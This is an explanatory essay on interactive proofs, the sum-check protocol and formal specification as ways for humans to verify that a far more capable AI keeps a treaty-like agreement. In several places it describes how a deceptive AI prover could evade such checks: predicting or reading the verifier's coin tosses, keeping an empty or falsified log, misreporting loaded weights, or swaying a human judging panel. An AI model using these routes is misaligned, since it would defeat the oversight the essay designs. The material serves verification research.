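# Interactive proofs and the checking of claims made by a much stronger party

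## What it means for a weak party to check a stronger one

An interactive proof is a procedure in which a party with little computing power questions a far more powerful party and then accepts or rejects its claim. The weaker party does not have to trust the stronger one. Computer scientists developed the idea in the 1980s within complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, and cryptographers have built on it since.

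The idea bears on a problem that may arise with very capable AI. Suppose humans have an agreement with an AI system that can compute far more and argue far better than they can, and the AI reports that it is keeping the agreement. The humans cannot redo its work. They should also give little weight to how convincing its explanations sound, because a system that can out-argue them can presumably defend a false report as well as a true one. They need a test that a false report will fail no matter how clever the AI is.

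*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) applies the classical theory of interactive proofs to AI. In its running example, a powerful AI can solve every programming task, but nobody can follow how it works, and a weaker, trusted AI has to decide whether the resulting code does what the task required. Hammond and Adam-Day train both systems as neural networks and let the weaker one learn how to ask its questions, whereas in the classical theory a mathematician fixes the questions beforehand and proves what they guarantee.

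### Checking and finding

Solving a hard sudoku may take an hour of guessing and backtracking, but checking a filled-in grid takes a minute. The checker confirms that each of the nine rows, columns and boxes holds the digits 1 to 9 once, and that the original clues are still in place. The checker doesn't need to be good at sudoku or to trust whoever filled in the grid.

Complexity theorists say that a yes-or-no question is in the class NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check quickly, and if nothing passes the check when the true answer is "no". "Quickly" means in polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The certificate's length must be limited in the same way. For the question "does this grid have a solution?", with grids of any size, the certificate is the solution. Most researchers believe that some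 problems in NP cannot be solved quickly, but nobody has proved it. In November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs of an algebraic analogue of that conjecture. Root.cz noted in *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that these proofs do not automatically settle the original.

Mathematics has a looser version of the same gap. In July 2026 an OpenAI model produced a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a statement about networks that had been open for about fifty years. "Surprisingly, the proof is short," the Princeton mathematician Noga Alon told Howlett (2026) in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* (2026), the model needed just under an hour and 64 subagents working in parallel, and mathematicians had not yet fully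 verified the proof. A proof in prose is harder to check than a sudoku because a reader can miss a gap in the reasoning.

Claims that something does *not* exist are harder to check. Babai, in *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* (1990), explains why with a fable. King Arthur orders Merlin, who is infinitely intelligent but never trusted, to marry off 150 knights to 150 ladies so that every couple likes each other. Merlin sees at once that this is impossible. As evidence, he first offers a diagram of each of the 150! possible arrangements, with the flaw marked in each. Arthur rejects this because reading them all would take longer than the lifetime of the universe. Merlin then learns of a theorem by the mathematician Dénes Kőnig and returns with a list of 79 knights who between them like only 78 ladies. Arthur can check the list against the chart of who likes whom, and 79 knights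 cannot each marry a different one of 78 ladies.

Arthur next orders a seating plan for the round table in which every knight can sit in peace beside his neighbours. Again no such plan exists, but this time Merlin knows of no theorem that would give him a short certificate of that, and he is imprisoned in a cave for failing to produce a plan. An AI that really is keeping an agreement could often be in the same position, because it would have to show that something does not exist, such as a training run over the limit or a hidden data centre.

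### Prover and verifier

A stronger party can convince a weaker one by answering its questions as well as by giving it a written proof. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) compares NP to proofs that can be written down in a book, and interactive proof systems to proofs that a lecturer explains in class, where the audience can interrupt with questions.

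The *prover* makes a claim about some input that both parties have in front of them. The *verifier* is a program that runs in polynomial time and can toss coins. The two exchange messages until the verifier accepts or rejects. Two conditions make this a proof system:

- *Completeness*: if the claim is true, a prover that follows the procedure gets the verifier to accept, with probability close to 1.
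- *Soundness*: if the claim is false, then whatever the prover does, the verifier accepts with at most a small stated probability, the *soundness error*.

The exact thresholds matter little, because the verifier can repeat the procedure with new coin flips to make the chance of error as small as needed. Babai's version can therefore allow a false claim to pass up to one time in three.

Interactive proofs are of interest when the prover might be a superintelligence because their soundness holds whatever the prover does, regardless of its honesty, speed or ingenuity. As Goldwasser and colleagues point out, the verifier need not know what machine it is talking to, provided it can trust its own coin tosses. A weaker kind of system, called an *argument*, is sound only against provers with limited computing power, which is more worrying when nobody knows the prover's limits.

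A soundness error of one in a million means that a false claim is accepted with probability at most one in a million. The probability that an accepted claim is false also depends on how likely the prover was to lie in the first place. A rejection does not prove a breach, because completeness guarantees that a true claim will be accepted only if the prover cooperates. An AI that refuses to answer, or answers badly, has only failed to show compliance, and the agreement would have to specify the consequences of that failure.

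### Two graphs and a secret coin

A small example shows how a verifier can check a claim that it could not settle alone. A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles both have six points and six lines, and every point has two neighbours, but they are not isomorphic because only the hexagon is in one piece. Large graphs that are not isomorphic may have no such obvious difference.

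If two graphs are isomorphic, the relabelling is a certificate, so graph isomorphism is in NP. If they are not, the prover has to rule out every relabelling, and a graph with only 20 points already has about 2.4 × 10^18 of them. Nobody knows a kind of short certificate that works for every such pair. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (1991), gave an interactive proof instead. The prover claims that graphs A and B are not isomorphic, and each round runs as follows:

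1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose A or B.
2. It scrambles the labels of the chosen graph at random and sends the result, H, to the prover.
3. The prover answers "A" or "B".
4. The verifier rejects the claim if the answer does not match the coin.

If the claim is true, H is a relabelling of exactly one of the two graphs, and a prover powerful enough to test for isomorphism always answers correctly. If the prover is lying, A and B are the same graph under different labels. The verifier can then produce any given H by scrambling A in exactly as many ways as by scrambling B, so H is equally likely to have come from either. The prover can only guess, with a one-in-two chance of being right each time, so it passes 20 rounds with probability 2^-20, or one in 1,048,576. Greater intelligence doesn't help it, because H contains no information about the coin toss. The verifier only has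 to shuffle labels and compare 20 answers with 20 coin tosses.

Whether 20 rounds are enough depends on the stakes. A prover that could try a false claim every day for fifty years, with no penalty for failing, would have about a 1.7 percent chance of getting one past 20 rounds. With 60 rounds, the chance drops below one in ten trillion. Eventually, more rounds stop helping. Babai and Moran (1988) discuss a randomised test for prime numbers whose error is under 2^-1000 after a thousand repetitions, and observe that multiple hardware failures are far more likely than such an error.

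Algorithms for the graph isomorphism problem have become faster since 1991, when the best known one took time exponential in roughly the square root of the number of points. Babai's *Graph Isomorphism in Quasipolynomial Time* (2015) lowered this to a bound only somewhat above polynomial. The survey *Recent Advances on the Graph Isomorphism Problem* (2020) lists the problem's exact complexity as a major open question. A faster algorithm narrows the gap between what the prover and the verifier can do, but it does not weaken the verifier's guarantee, which never depended on the problem being hard.

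### Why the questions and the coins matter

If the verifier tossed no coins, the prover could work out every question beforehand and write out the whole conversation as an ordinary NP certificate. Goldreich and colleagues note that interaction with such a verifier therefore proves nothing beyond NP. They also report that systems with no chance of accepting a false claim are limited to NP, so the extra power depends on allowing a small chance of that error.

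In the graph protocol, the verifier must also keep its coin flips secret. A prover that saw them could repeat them back and pass every round. So could a prover that read the verifier's memory or predicted its random number generator, which is a practical worry when the prover is an AI that is good at breaking into computers.

Hiding the verifier's coin tosses is less essential in general than it looks here. Two versions of interactive proofs appeared independently in 1985. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff wanted to capture as many efficiently checkable claims as possible, and they let the verifier hide its coins. Babai wanted only a slight extension of NP that would take in certain problems about groups of matrices, and his verifier, Arthur, shows every coin toss to the prover, Merlin. The next year, Goldwasser and Sipser (1986) proved in *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof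 Systems* that the two versions can establish the same claims if the public-coin version is allowed two extra messages. However, as *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs* (2021) points out, their conversion makes the honest prover's work grow faster than any polynomial. Around the end of the decade, researchers found that interactive proofs reach far beyond NP, to every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory (the theorem IP = PSPACE).

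Even when the coins are public, the prover must not learn them before the verifier reveals them, and someone has to vouch that it did not. Babai and Moran saw that this makes such proofs hard to pass on. Anyone can recheck an old certificate, but a record of the graph protocol convinces only those who believe that the coins were random and hidden, because a verifier colluding with the prover could have invented the record. Babai and Moran suggest a generally trusted coin tosser, or a committee with at least one trustworthy member. An agreement between an AI and all of humanity would need some arrangement of this sort, since most people would not be present for the exchange.

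### Commitments and hashes

If the members of a committee take turns announcing random numbers and then combine them, the last to speak can choose a number that gives the result they want. A *commitment*, the digital counterpart of a sealed envelope, prevents this. Each member first publishes a short value that fixes their number without revealing it, and they reveal their numbers only after everyone has published.

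The usual tool for making a commitment is a *hash function*, which turns a file of any length into a short string, often of 256 bits. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different string. To hide something guessable, such as a single bit, the sender adds a long random string before hashing. Nobody should be able to find two files with the same hash, but such files must exist because there are far more possible files than hashes, so the security of the hash rests on the belief that finding them is too hard. The graph protocol doesn't depend on such a belief, which matters if the party making the commitment is much better at mathematics than the people who designed the hash.

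### A specimen agreement

A concrete agreement makes it easier to see where these tools apply. The following one is invented, and nobody has proposed or signed it.

1. *Design.* The control software that the AI supplies meets a specification that humans have written.
2. *Identity.* The model in service is the one that the parties registered at signing.
3. *Training.* No training run exceeds a fixed number of operations.
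4. *Inventory.* The AI controls no computing hardware outside declared sites.
5. *Territory.* The AI builds nothing in areas reserved to humans.
6. *Influence.* The AI does not manipulate people.
7. *Duration.* The AI and its successors keep all of these terms for fifty years.

The AI is the prover throughout, and the verifier is a human institution or a program it runs. The design clause resembles Hammond and Adam-Day's coding example, but they assume that nobody can practically turn the task into a specification fit for standard formal tools, while the clause assumes that a written specification exists. The clauses on training, inventory, territory and influence all claim that something is absent, as did the claim that put Merlin in the cave.

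The graph protocol also started from two graphs that both parties could see. For the design clause, the parties can use a program and its specification instead. For the inventory clause, they would need a complete list of the world's computing hardware. The verifier has no such list and could hardly accept one from the prover.

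## Writing a treaty term as a statement that can be proved

A proof system needs a *predicate*, which is a statement about defined objects that is true or false and leaves nothing to judgement. An example is "Graphs A and B are not isomorphic." Most terms that lawyers and diplomats write, such as "The AI does not manipulate people," are not predicates. Somebody has to translate them into predicates, and no amount of checking the proof afterwards will reveal a mistake in the translation.

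*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to define compliance. A named authority publishes a predicate φ that a computer can always evaluate. Given signed inputs x, the AI's output y complies if φ(x, y) = 1, and the AI delivers a proof of this with the output.

### The identity clause as a formula

The specimen agreement's identity clause requires the deployed model to be the one the parties registered at signing. The clause's drafters have to settle five things.

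1. *Objects.* A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The parties hash the file of weights at signing and publish the result, h.
2. *Time span.* The clause covers every full hour from signing to the latest report. Call this set of times T.
3. *Relation.* The file of weights that a server has loaded must have the hash h.
4. *Quantifiers.* The relation must hold for every server on a list S and for every time in T. "On most servers" would be a different promise.
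5. *Inputs.* The value h comes from a public register, the list S from whoever runs the servers, and the hash of the loaded file from software on each server.

If H is the hash function and W(s, t) is the file loaded on server s at time t, the clause becomes:

for every s in S and every t in T: H(W(s, t)) = h

A program can check this formula quickly, but the formula covers much less than the English sentence. An AI's behaviour also depends on the instructions, tools and memory that its operators give it, and all of these can change while the weights stay the same. The operators could swap the model after one check and swap it back before the next. A server missing from S can run anything. The formula is also too strict, because rounding the weights to save memory changes the hash even if nobody could tell the two models apart in use.

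Drafters can fix some of this by hashing the instructions and tools as well, or by checking at random moments. But no wording can ensure that the formula's inputs are accurate. If a server reports the hash of one file and uses another to answer users, the formula is still true.

### What counts as one training run

The training clause looks easier because it already contains a number. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a draft treaty that would ban any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. They put the training of DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025, at 3 × 10^24. The limit for post-training, which is further training of an existing model, would be 10^23.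 States would have to report any run above 10^22 before it starts, and inspectors from the United States and China would have to approve it in writing.

With the main limit, the clause takes three lines:

R = the training runs in the log from signing to the latest report

C(r) = the number of operations in run r

for every r in R: C(r) ≤ 10^24

The first line depends on what counts as a run. Suppose a developer trains a model for 6 × 10^23 operations, saves it, and resumes a month later for another 6 × 10^23. This breaks the limit if it counts as one run, but may not if it counts as two. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, but this definition doesn't specify when one process ends and the next begins. If the second half counts as post-training, it breaks the stricter limit of 10^23 operations. But they define pre-training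 as the initial optimisation before any specialised adaptation, so a developer could argue that the second half is still pre-training.

Articles II to V of the draft, which contain the definitions and the limits, have no rule for adding separate runs together. A developer could pre-train a model with 9 × 10^23 operations, then run ten rounds of post-training at 9 × 10^22 each. The total is 1.8 × 10^24, but no single run exceeds its limit. The inspectors would see all eleven runs, since each is above 10^22, and could refuse approval, so the draft relies on their discretion for a case that the formula doesn't cover. Runs below 10^22 need no approval, but the draft also limits unmonitored clusters to the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a hundred runs of 9 × 10^21 operations would take such a cluster almost two years.

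A tighter formula would count by model instead of by run. If M is the list of models and A(m) is the set of all runs that contributed to model m, the clause becomes:

for every m in M: the sum of C(r) over all r in A(m) ≤ 10^24

Two half-size runs on the same model now count together, but the word "contributed" is hard to define. Developers often train a small model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) gives a standard way to estimate the number of operations this takes. Training a student with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6ND operations. Having the teacher score the same text adds 2 operations per teacher parameter per token, so a teacher ten times the student's size adds 20ND, more than three times the operations used to train the student. This estimate excludes the operations used to train the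 teacher.

Data that models generate for training raises the same problem. The project that *It's All Training* (2026) describes spent 10,804 hours of chip time on generating text and other inference, and 4,936 on training. A limit that covers only parameter updates would miss the larger share. Failed attempts and trial versions can matter even more. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) reports that in one speech-model project, the final models took less than 4 percent of all computation, while 71 percent went into designing the architecture and tuning the settings. Scher and colleagues' definition of a run does include large-scale searches over settings, as long as the searches update parameters.

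The proof also requires a value for C(r). Guidelines under the EU AI Act offer a hardware-based estimate, which *Thomson* (2026) applies to its own models. The estimate is the product of the number of chips, the running time, the chips' peak speed and the average share of that speed in use, summed over all blocks of work. An inspector can count chips and hours, but the share in use is harder to check from outside. For its large model, *Thomson* estimates that share from measurements on other runs.

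None of this addresses the reason for having a limit. Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to restrict what a trained system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they use computation as a proxy. The proxy weakens over time because, by an estimate they cite, the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, 10^24 operations would achieve what takes 2.4 × 10^26 at signing. Their draft therefore also restricts research into better algorithms and lets a technical body change the thresholds.

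### Six forms of promise

Whether a term can be proved depends more on its logical form than on its wording. Most terms take one of the forms in this table or combine several.

| Form | Example | What a proof system can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| There is a record such that ... | Both inspectors signed an approval before the run began | Accept it: the prover produces the record |
| For every item on a finite list | Every run in the log stayed under the limit | Accept it, given the list |
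| Nothing anywhere | The AI controls no undeclared hardware | Nothing, until someone bounds the search |
| At all future times | The AI's successors keep the terms for fifty years | Check the time that has passed, or reason about a fixed program |
| If asked, it would | The AI would have reported a fault if anyone had asked | Test or analyse a fixed program on stated questions |
| Undefined words | The AI does not manipulate people | Nothing, until a defined test or a judge's answer replaces the word |

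Avni and colleagues set similar limits. Their system accepts first-order logic with bounded quantification, in which every "for all" and "there is" ranges over a stated finite set. It also accepts statements about how measured signals behave over a limited period. They have built working examples for tax computation, autonomous vehicles and the transparency of recommendations. They exclude free prose, the authenticity of the inputs, and whether the specification is the right one.

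These forms combine well as long as every range is finite. The approval rule in the draft treaty would read: for every run in the log that used more than 10^22 operations, there is a document that both inspectors signed before the run began. A prover can establish this for a log of any realistic length.

Proof systems can also handle some claims of absence, as the graph protocol did. Interaction lets a verifier check a claim about a set far too long to read, but the set must still be defined. The two graphs determine the complete set of relabellings, whereas the inventory clause does not determine the complete set of places where hardware could be.

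Treaty drafters handle this by splitting "nothing anywhere" into a finite list and a claim that nothing exists outside it. Scher and colleagues require each state to register all its chip clusters above the 16-chip limit within 120 days and to update the register at least every 90 days. Claims about registered clusters can then be written as predicates. Intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and inspectors are relied on to detect unregistered clusters. Finding one would disprove the claim that none exist, but a search that finds none would not prove it.

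Promises about the future have the opposite problem, because the set of times is clear but most of the data does not exist yet. A log can show that the AI kept a term until yesterday. To cover the future as well, the prover would have to show that a particular program cannot break the term on any input. People can do this for some programs that they wrote with such a proof in mind, but Rice's theorem rules out a general method for all programs, and the proof no longer applies once someone replaces the program.

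Conditional promises are common in proposals for bargains with AI systems. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2024) proposes giving AIs the right to make contracts and hold property, so that both sides gain more from trade than from conflict. *Making Deals with Early Schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, 2025) considers paying misaligned models to reveal their misalignment or to do useful safety work. The human side of such a deal is easy to formalise as a statement that a record exists of a payment of a certain size by a certain date. The AI's side is much harder. "The model worked as hard as it could" compares what the model did with what it would have done if it had tried harder, and no record shows what it would have done. "The model disclosed all its hidden aims" is a claim that its neural network contains no others. The parties could instead agree on payment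 for a result, such as software that meets a written specification, and give up any claim about effort.

The draft treaty also contains a promise of this type. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which would be too dangerous to test by experiment. The draft avoids the need for such a test through a legal presumption that unauthorised development above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. The parties then only have to establish facts about authorisation and operations.

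For words such as "harm" and "manipulate", drafters can either substitute something measurable or let a human panel decide and make its signed verdict an input to the predicate. With a panel, the predicate becomes "there is a signed verdict", which is trivial to prove. The proof then adds nothing to the panel's judgement, and a superintelligence might well be able to sway the panel. Debate between two AIs is one proposal for helping such judges.

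### The specification gap

The *specification gap* is the difference between the statement somebody proved and the one people meant. A dispute over a famous equation in autumn 2026 shows several versions of it.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and a long-standing question is whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had proved that one can. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), about ten thousand agents worked for 88 hours on the proof, which fills a 166-page report. They then spent 17 hours writing a version in Lean, a formal language that lets a program check every step of a proof.

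The first gap is between what the theorem states and the problem it is said to resolve. OpenAI proved the breakdown for a fluid under a smooth outside force and regards this as resolving the prize problem, whose official wording includes such cases. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* points out that most people mean the problem without an outside force. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) calls the forced case "far more questionable". The Lean checker cannot settle this disagreement, because both sides agree on what the theorem states but disagree on whether it resolves the prize problem. Parties to a treaty could likewise disagree about whether a report that meets the literal wording of a term does what the term was meant to require.

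Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found a different mismatch, between OpenAI's paper and its Lean code. In Lemma 8.6, the paper controls the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest result in the Lean code needs m + 5, so it is weaker. The code needs the extra derivative because it sums a series whose terms shrink like a fourth power, while the terms in the paper's series shrink like a third power. The paper and the code also prove different bounds on the effect of pressure, using different arguments.

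Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the theorem. Their finding is that certifying the code does not certify the argument in the paper, and they make no claim about whether that argument is right or wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen believes the code reflects a genuine solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs.

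In a small experiment, Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a true statement about a polynomial, with a faulty proof that factorised the polynomial wrongly, and asked for the same argument in Lean. ChatGPT returned a valid proof with the correct factors. An AI judged only on whether Lean accepts its proof has a strong incentive to replace an argument that doesn't work.

This mismatch is less of a problem for a treaty, because a verifier who wants to know whether the control software meets its specification needs only the final statement to be right. The mismatch does matter if people also rely on the AI's written explanation, for instance to decide which parts of the software they can safely modify.

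A wrong final statement would be much worse, and Bastounis and colleagues construct an example. They define a number as the smallest n for which an equation has no solution, and make a trivial claim about a fraction that depends on that number. One of the equations they use has a solution for every n, so the number does not exist and the claim is meaningless. A natural translation into Lean still passes, because Lean's operation for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty.

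The training clause has the same weakness. "Every run in the log stayed under the limit" is true if the log is empty. "The largest run was under the limit" is also true if the software assigns an empty log a largest run of zero. An AI that records nothing would pass both versions with a valid proof. A drafter who notices this can add a condition, such as that the log match the electricity the data centre used, but this closes only the loopholes someone has noticed.

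Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI can detect every such failure, because deciding whether definitions of this kind refer to anything is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a problem that no program can always solve. Their result covers an infinite family of definitions, whereas a treaty contains a few dozen, and its drafters can choose ones that obviously refer to something. The practical evidence is more worrying. In spring 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AIs doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Lean users soon disputed this, and one reported that he couldn't find a single accurately translated target statement in one of the books.

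Coquand (2026), in *Unit*, presents a simple proof checker that partly helps. It reports which definitions it had to open at each step, so a reader can compare its work with the written argument. He acknowledges that even a perfect match cannot rule out an incorrectly translated statement. People therefore still have to read the statement and every definition it depends on, which is feasible if those fill a few pages, even when the proof runs to millions of lines.

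### Whether safety has a specification

Researchers disagree about how far this approach can go. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, propose building powerful AI that provably meets human-specified requirements. They expect AI to find the proofs and a small trusted program to check them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) describes three components: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that certifies that the AI meets the specification according to the model.

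Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that a proof concerns symbols, and that the threats people fear most are too complex to represent in symbols. Proving that an AI's actions will not harm anyone would require a reliable model of human bodies and societies and enough measurements to run it, and nobody has either.

The framework of Dalrymple and colleagues offers a partial answer. Its guarantees hold relative to a model, which may be uncertain because a guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm. The specification also does not need to define harm exactly if it excludes more than necessary. Consider a machine that makes DNA to order. Proving that none of its products could ever hurt anyone would require most of biology, but proving that it makes only sequences on an approved list requires comparing strings. Whether everything on the list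 is harmless is still a judgement about the world, but experts can examine a list of fixed length.

Later work supports each side on a different point. AI systems have become very good at finding formal proofs, as Tegmark and Omohundro expected. Bastounis and colleagues mention a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem by Anthropic that is 13 million lines long. Progress on specifications has been slower. Avni and colleagues set aside the correctness of specifications as a separate problem, Scher and colleagues wanted to limit capability but settled for counting operations, and the textbook project ran into trouble even in mathematics, where the objects already have exact definitions.

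The disagreement is therefore about whether a term has a provable substitute that is strict enough to prevent the harm but loose enough for the parties to accept. The design clause may well have one, since engineers already write specifications for control software. For the influence clause, the parties could agree that the AI sends people only messages from an approved list. A program could check compliance against a complete log of the AI's messages. This rule would prevent a great deal of manipulation, but it would also stop the AI from answering any question that the list's writers had not foreseen.

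## Checking by questioning: the sum-check protocol and IP = PSPACE

A predicate over a finite set can still be hard to check, because the set may be too large to go through. The graph protocol avoided this difficulty for one problem by using a property of graphs. In 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published a more general method, the sum-check protocol. The prover states the total of a very long sum, and the verifier checks it with a few short questions. Many other claims, including claims that something does not exist, can be rewritten as claims about such a sum.

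The protocol relies on the fact that two different polynomials of degree d or less have the same value at no more than d points. Two different straight lines, for example, cross at most once. If the prover sends a wrong polynomial, it will differ from the right one at almost any point the verifier picks at random.

### The protocol step by step

Let g be a polynomial in m variables that both parties know. The prover claims that the values of g add up to C when every variable runs through 0 and 1, which makes 2^m values. The parties do all arithmetic modulo a prime p, so they keep only the remainder after dividing by p. The lecture notes in MIT's *SumCheck* (2026) set out the exchange as follows:

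1. The prover leaves the first variable open, calls it X, adds up g over all 0/1 values of the other variables, and sends the resulting polynomial in X.
2. The verifier checks that the polynomial's degree is no higher than it should be, and that its values at 0 and 1 add up to C.
3. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to p − 1 and sends it to the prover as a challenge. The value of the prover's polynomial at that number becomes the new claim, about a sum with one variable fewer.
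4. They do the same for each remaining variable.
5. When no variables are left, the verifier puts all its random numbers into g and accepts only if the result equals the last claim.

Let p = 101 and g = x1x2 + 2x2x3 + x3. The values of g over the eight inputs add up to 10, so an honest prover claims that the sum is 10.

- *Round 1.* The prover sends 2X + 4. Its values at 0 and 1 are 4 and 6, which add up to 10. The verifier draws 5, so the new claim is 2 × 5 + 4 = 14.
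- *Round 2.* With x1 set to 5, the prover sends 12X + 1. The values 1 and 13 add up to 14. The verifier draws 7, and the new claim is 85.
- *Round 3.* With x2 set to 7, the prover sends 15X + 35. The values 35 and 50 add up to 85. The verifier draws 20, which gives 335, or 32 modulo 101.
- *Final check.* The verifier computes g(5, 7, 20) = 35 + 280 + 20 = 335, which is also 32 modulo 101, and accepts.

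Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 11. It cannot send 2X + 4, because the verifier would see that the values add up to 10. It has to send a different line, such as 3X + 4, whose values 4 and 7 add up to 11. At the challenge 5 this line gives 19, but the true value is 14. The prover now has a second false claim to defend, so it needs a second false line, and then a third. With the same challenges, the run could go like this:

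| Round | True line | False line | Challenge | True value | False value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2X + 4 | 3X + 4 | 5 | 14 | 19 |
| 2 | 12X + 1 | 17X + 1 | 7 | 85 | 19 |
| 3 | 15X + 35 | 50X + 35 | 20 | 32 | 25 |

Each false line passes the check on its values at 0 and 1, so the verifier notices nothing during the three rounds. It catches the lie at the end, when it computes g(5, 7, 20) itself and gets 32 instead of 25.

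### The chance that a lie survives

The false line 3X + 4 crosses the true line 2X + 4 at X = 0. If the verifier had drawn 0 in the first round, the claim left to check would have been true. The prover could then have answered honestly for the rest of the run, and the verifier would have accepted the false total of 11.

A lying prover can choose almost freely where its line crosses the true one, but it must choose before it sees the challenge, so it has at most a 1 in 101 chance of going undetected in each round. Over three rounds the chance is at most 3/101, about 3 percent.

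In general, the soundness error is at most m × d / p, where d is the highest degree of any variable in g. MIT's notes include a small example with two variables modulo 7, where the bound is 2/7, far too high for serious use. A larger prime lowers the bound and adds little work, because the parties only have to handle longer numbers. With the prime 2^61 − 1, the bound in the three-variable example falls to about 3/2^61, or one in 770 quadrillion. The prime should also be larger than any plausible total, because totals that differ by a multiple of the prime are indistinguishable, as 10 and 111 are modulo 101.

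With three variables, the verifier would do better to add up the eight values itself. With 60 variables there are 2^60 values, and a computer adding a billion per second would need 37 years to sum them. The protocol takes only 60 short rounds and one evaluation of g. If g has degree 1 in each variable, the verifier's chance of accepting a false total is below one in 10^16.

### Why intelligence does not help the liar

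The error bound comes from counting the points where two polynomials can cross, so it doesn't depend on how fast the prover computes or what information it has. Even a prover that could solve every problem in mathematics would have to commit to a line before seeing the challenge, and would have at most a 3 in 101 chance of getting a false claim accepted. Cryptographers call this *statistical soundness*. It matters most when the prover is far more capable than humans, because they don't need to estimate what it can do. Arguments, which have only computational soundness, require such an estimate.

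The guarantee holds only if the prover can't predict the verifier's random numbers. Unlike the verifier in the graph protocol, the sum-check verifier can reveal every random number, but only after the prover has sent the polynomial for that round. A prover that knew in advance that the first challenge would be 5 could send 58X + 27. Modulo 101, this line's values at 0 and 1 add up to 11, as the false claim requires, and its value at 5 is 14, the true value. The prover could then answer honestly in every later round and pass. The same trick always works against a verifier with a fixed list of questions, which illustrates why interactive proofs can't go beyond NP if the verifier makes no random choices.

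The verifier also has to compute the last value of g without the prover's help. If it asked the prover for g(5, 7, 20), the lying prover in the table would answer 25, and the verifier would accept the false claim. Computing the value is easy when g is a short formula. But if g encodes a body of data, such as the log of training runs in the specimen agreement, the verifier has to read the whole log once to evaluate g at a random point.

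### Turning logic into algebra

Lund and his co-authors used sum-check to settle questions of logic. A logical formula combines variables that are true or false with "and", "or" and "not". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, three rules turn any such formula into a polynomial:

- "not a" becomes 1 − a.
- "a and b" becomes ab.
- "a or b" becomes a + b − ab.

The formula "(x or y) and (not x or z)" becomes (x + y − xy)(1 − x + xz). This polynomial equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, so its sum over all 0/1 inputs is the number of ways to make the formula true, which here is 4 out of 8. The verifier can check that number with sum-check. Because x appears twice in the formula, the polynomial has degree 2 in x, so the prover's message about x may be a quadratic instead of a line.

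A claim that *nothing* satisfies a formula becomes the claim that the sum is 0. Merlin needed this when he could not prove to King Arthur that no peaceful seating plan existed. Let one variable stand for each statement of the form "this knight sits in that seat", which gives 22,500 variables for 150 knights and 150 seats. A formula can then require that every seat holds exactly one knight and that all neighbours get on. A 900-bit prime is larger than 150!, the number of possible plans, so a sum of 0 modulo that prime means that no plan works. Merlin still has to compute the polynomials, which he can do because he is infinitely intelligent, while Arthur only has to ask 22,500 questions.

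The method works because it replaces truth values with numbers like 5, which mean nothing in logic. Suppose that exactly one of the 2^60 assignments of true and false to a formula's variables makes it true, and the prover claims that none does. A verifier that tested random assignments would almost certainly miss the exception. But the formula's polynomial differs from the zero polynomial, and two different polynomials of low degree differ almost everywhere when their inputs range over a large field. The single exception therefore changes the polynomial's value at nearly every point the verifier might check. The verifier needs the complete formula for this check, so the formula cannot include terms that refer to a human judge, because nobody can ask the judge about a case in which a variable equals 5.

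### What Shamir added

At the 1990 conference where Lund and his co-authors presented their result, Adi Shamir showed how to extend the method to formulas with alternating quantifiers, such as "for every x there is a y such that for every z ...". Questions about games have this form. White can force a win if White has a move such that, for every reply by Black, White has another move, and so on until White wins.

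Two more rules turn quantifiers into algebra. If P(x) is the polynomial for a statement about x, then "for every x" becomes P(0) × P(1), and "there is an x" becomes P(0) + P(1) − P(0)P(1). Unlike plain counting, these rules can raise the degree of the remaining variables. For example, in the statement "for every x there is a y that differs from x", the polynomial for "x and y differ" is x + y − 2xy. Removing "there is a y" gives x + (1 − x) − x(1 − x) = 1 − x + x^2, which raises the degree of x from 1 to 2. Each further quantifier can double the degree, so after 60 quantifiers it could exceed 10^17, and the prover could not write down its messages.

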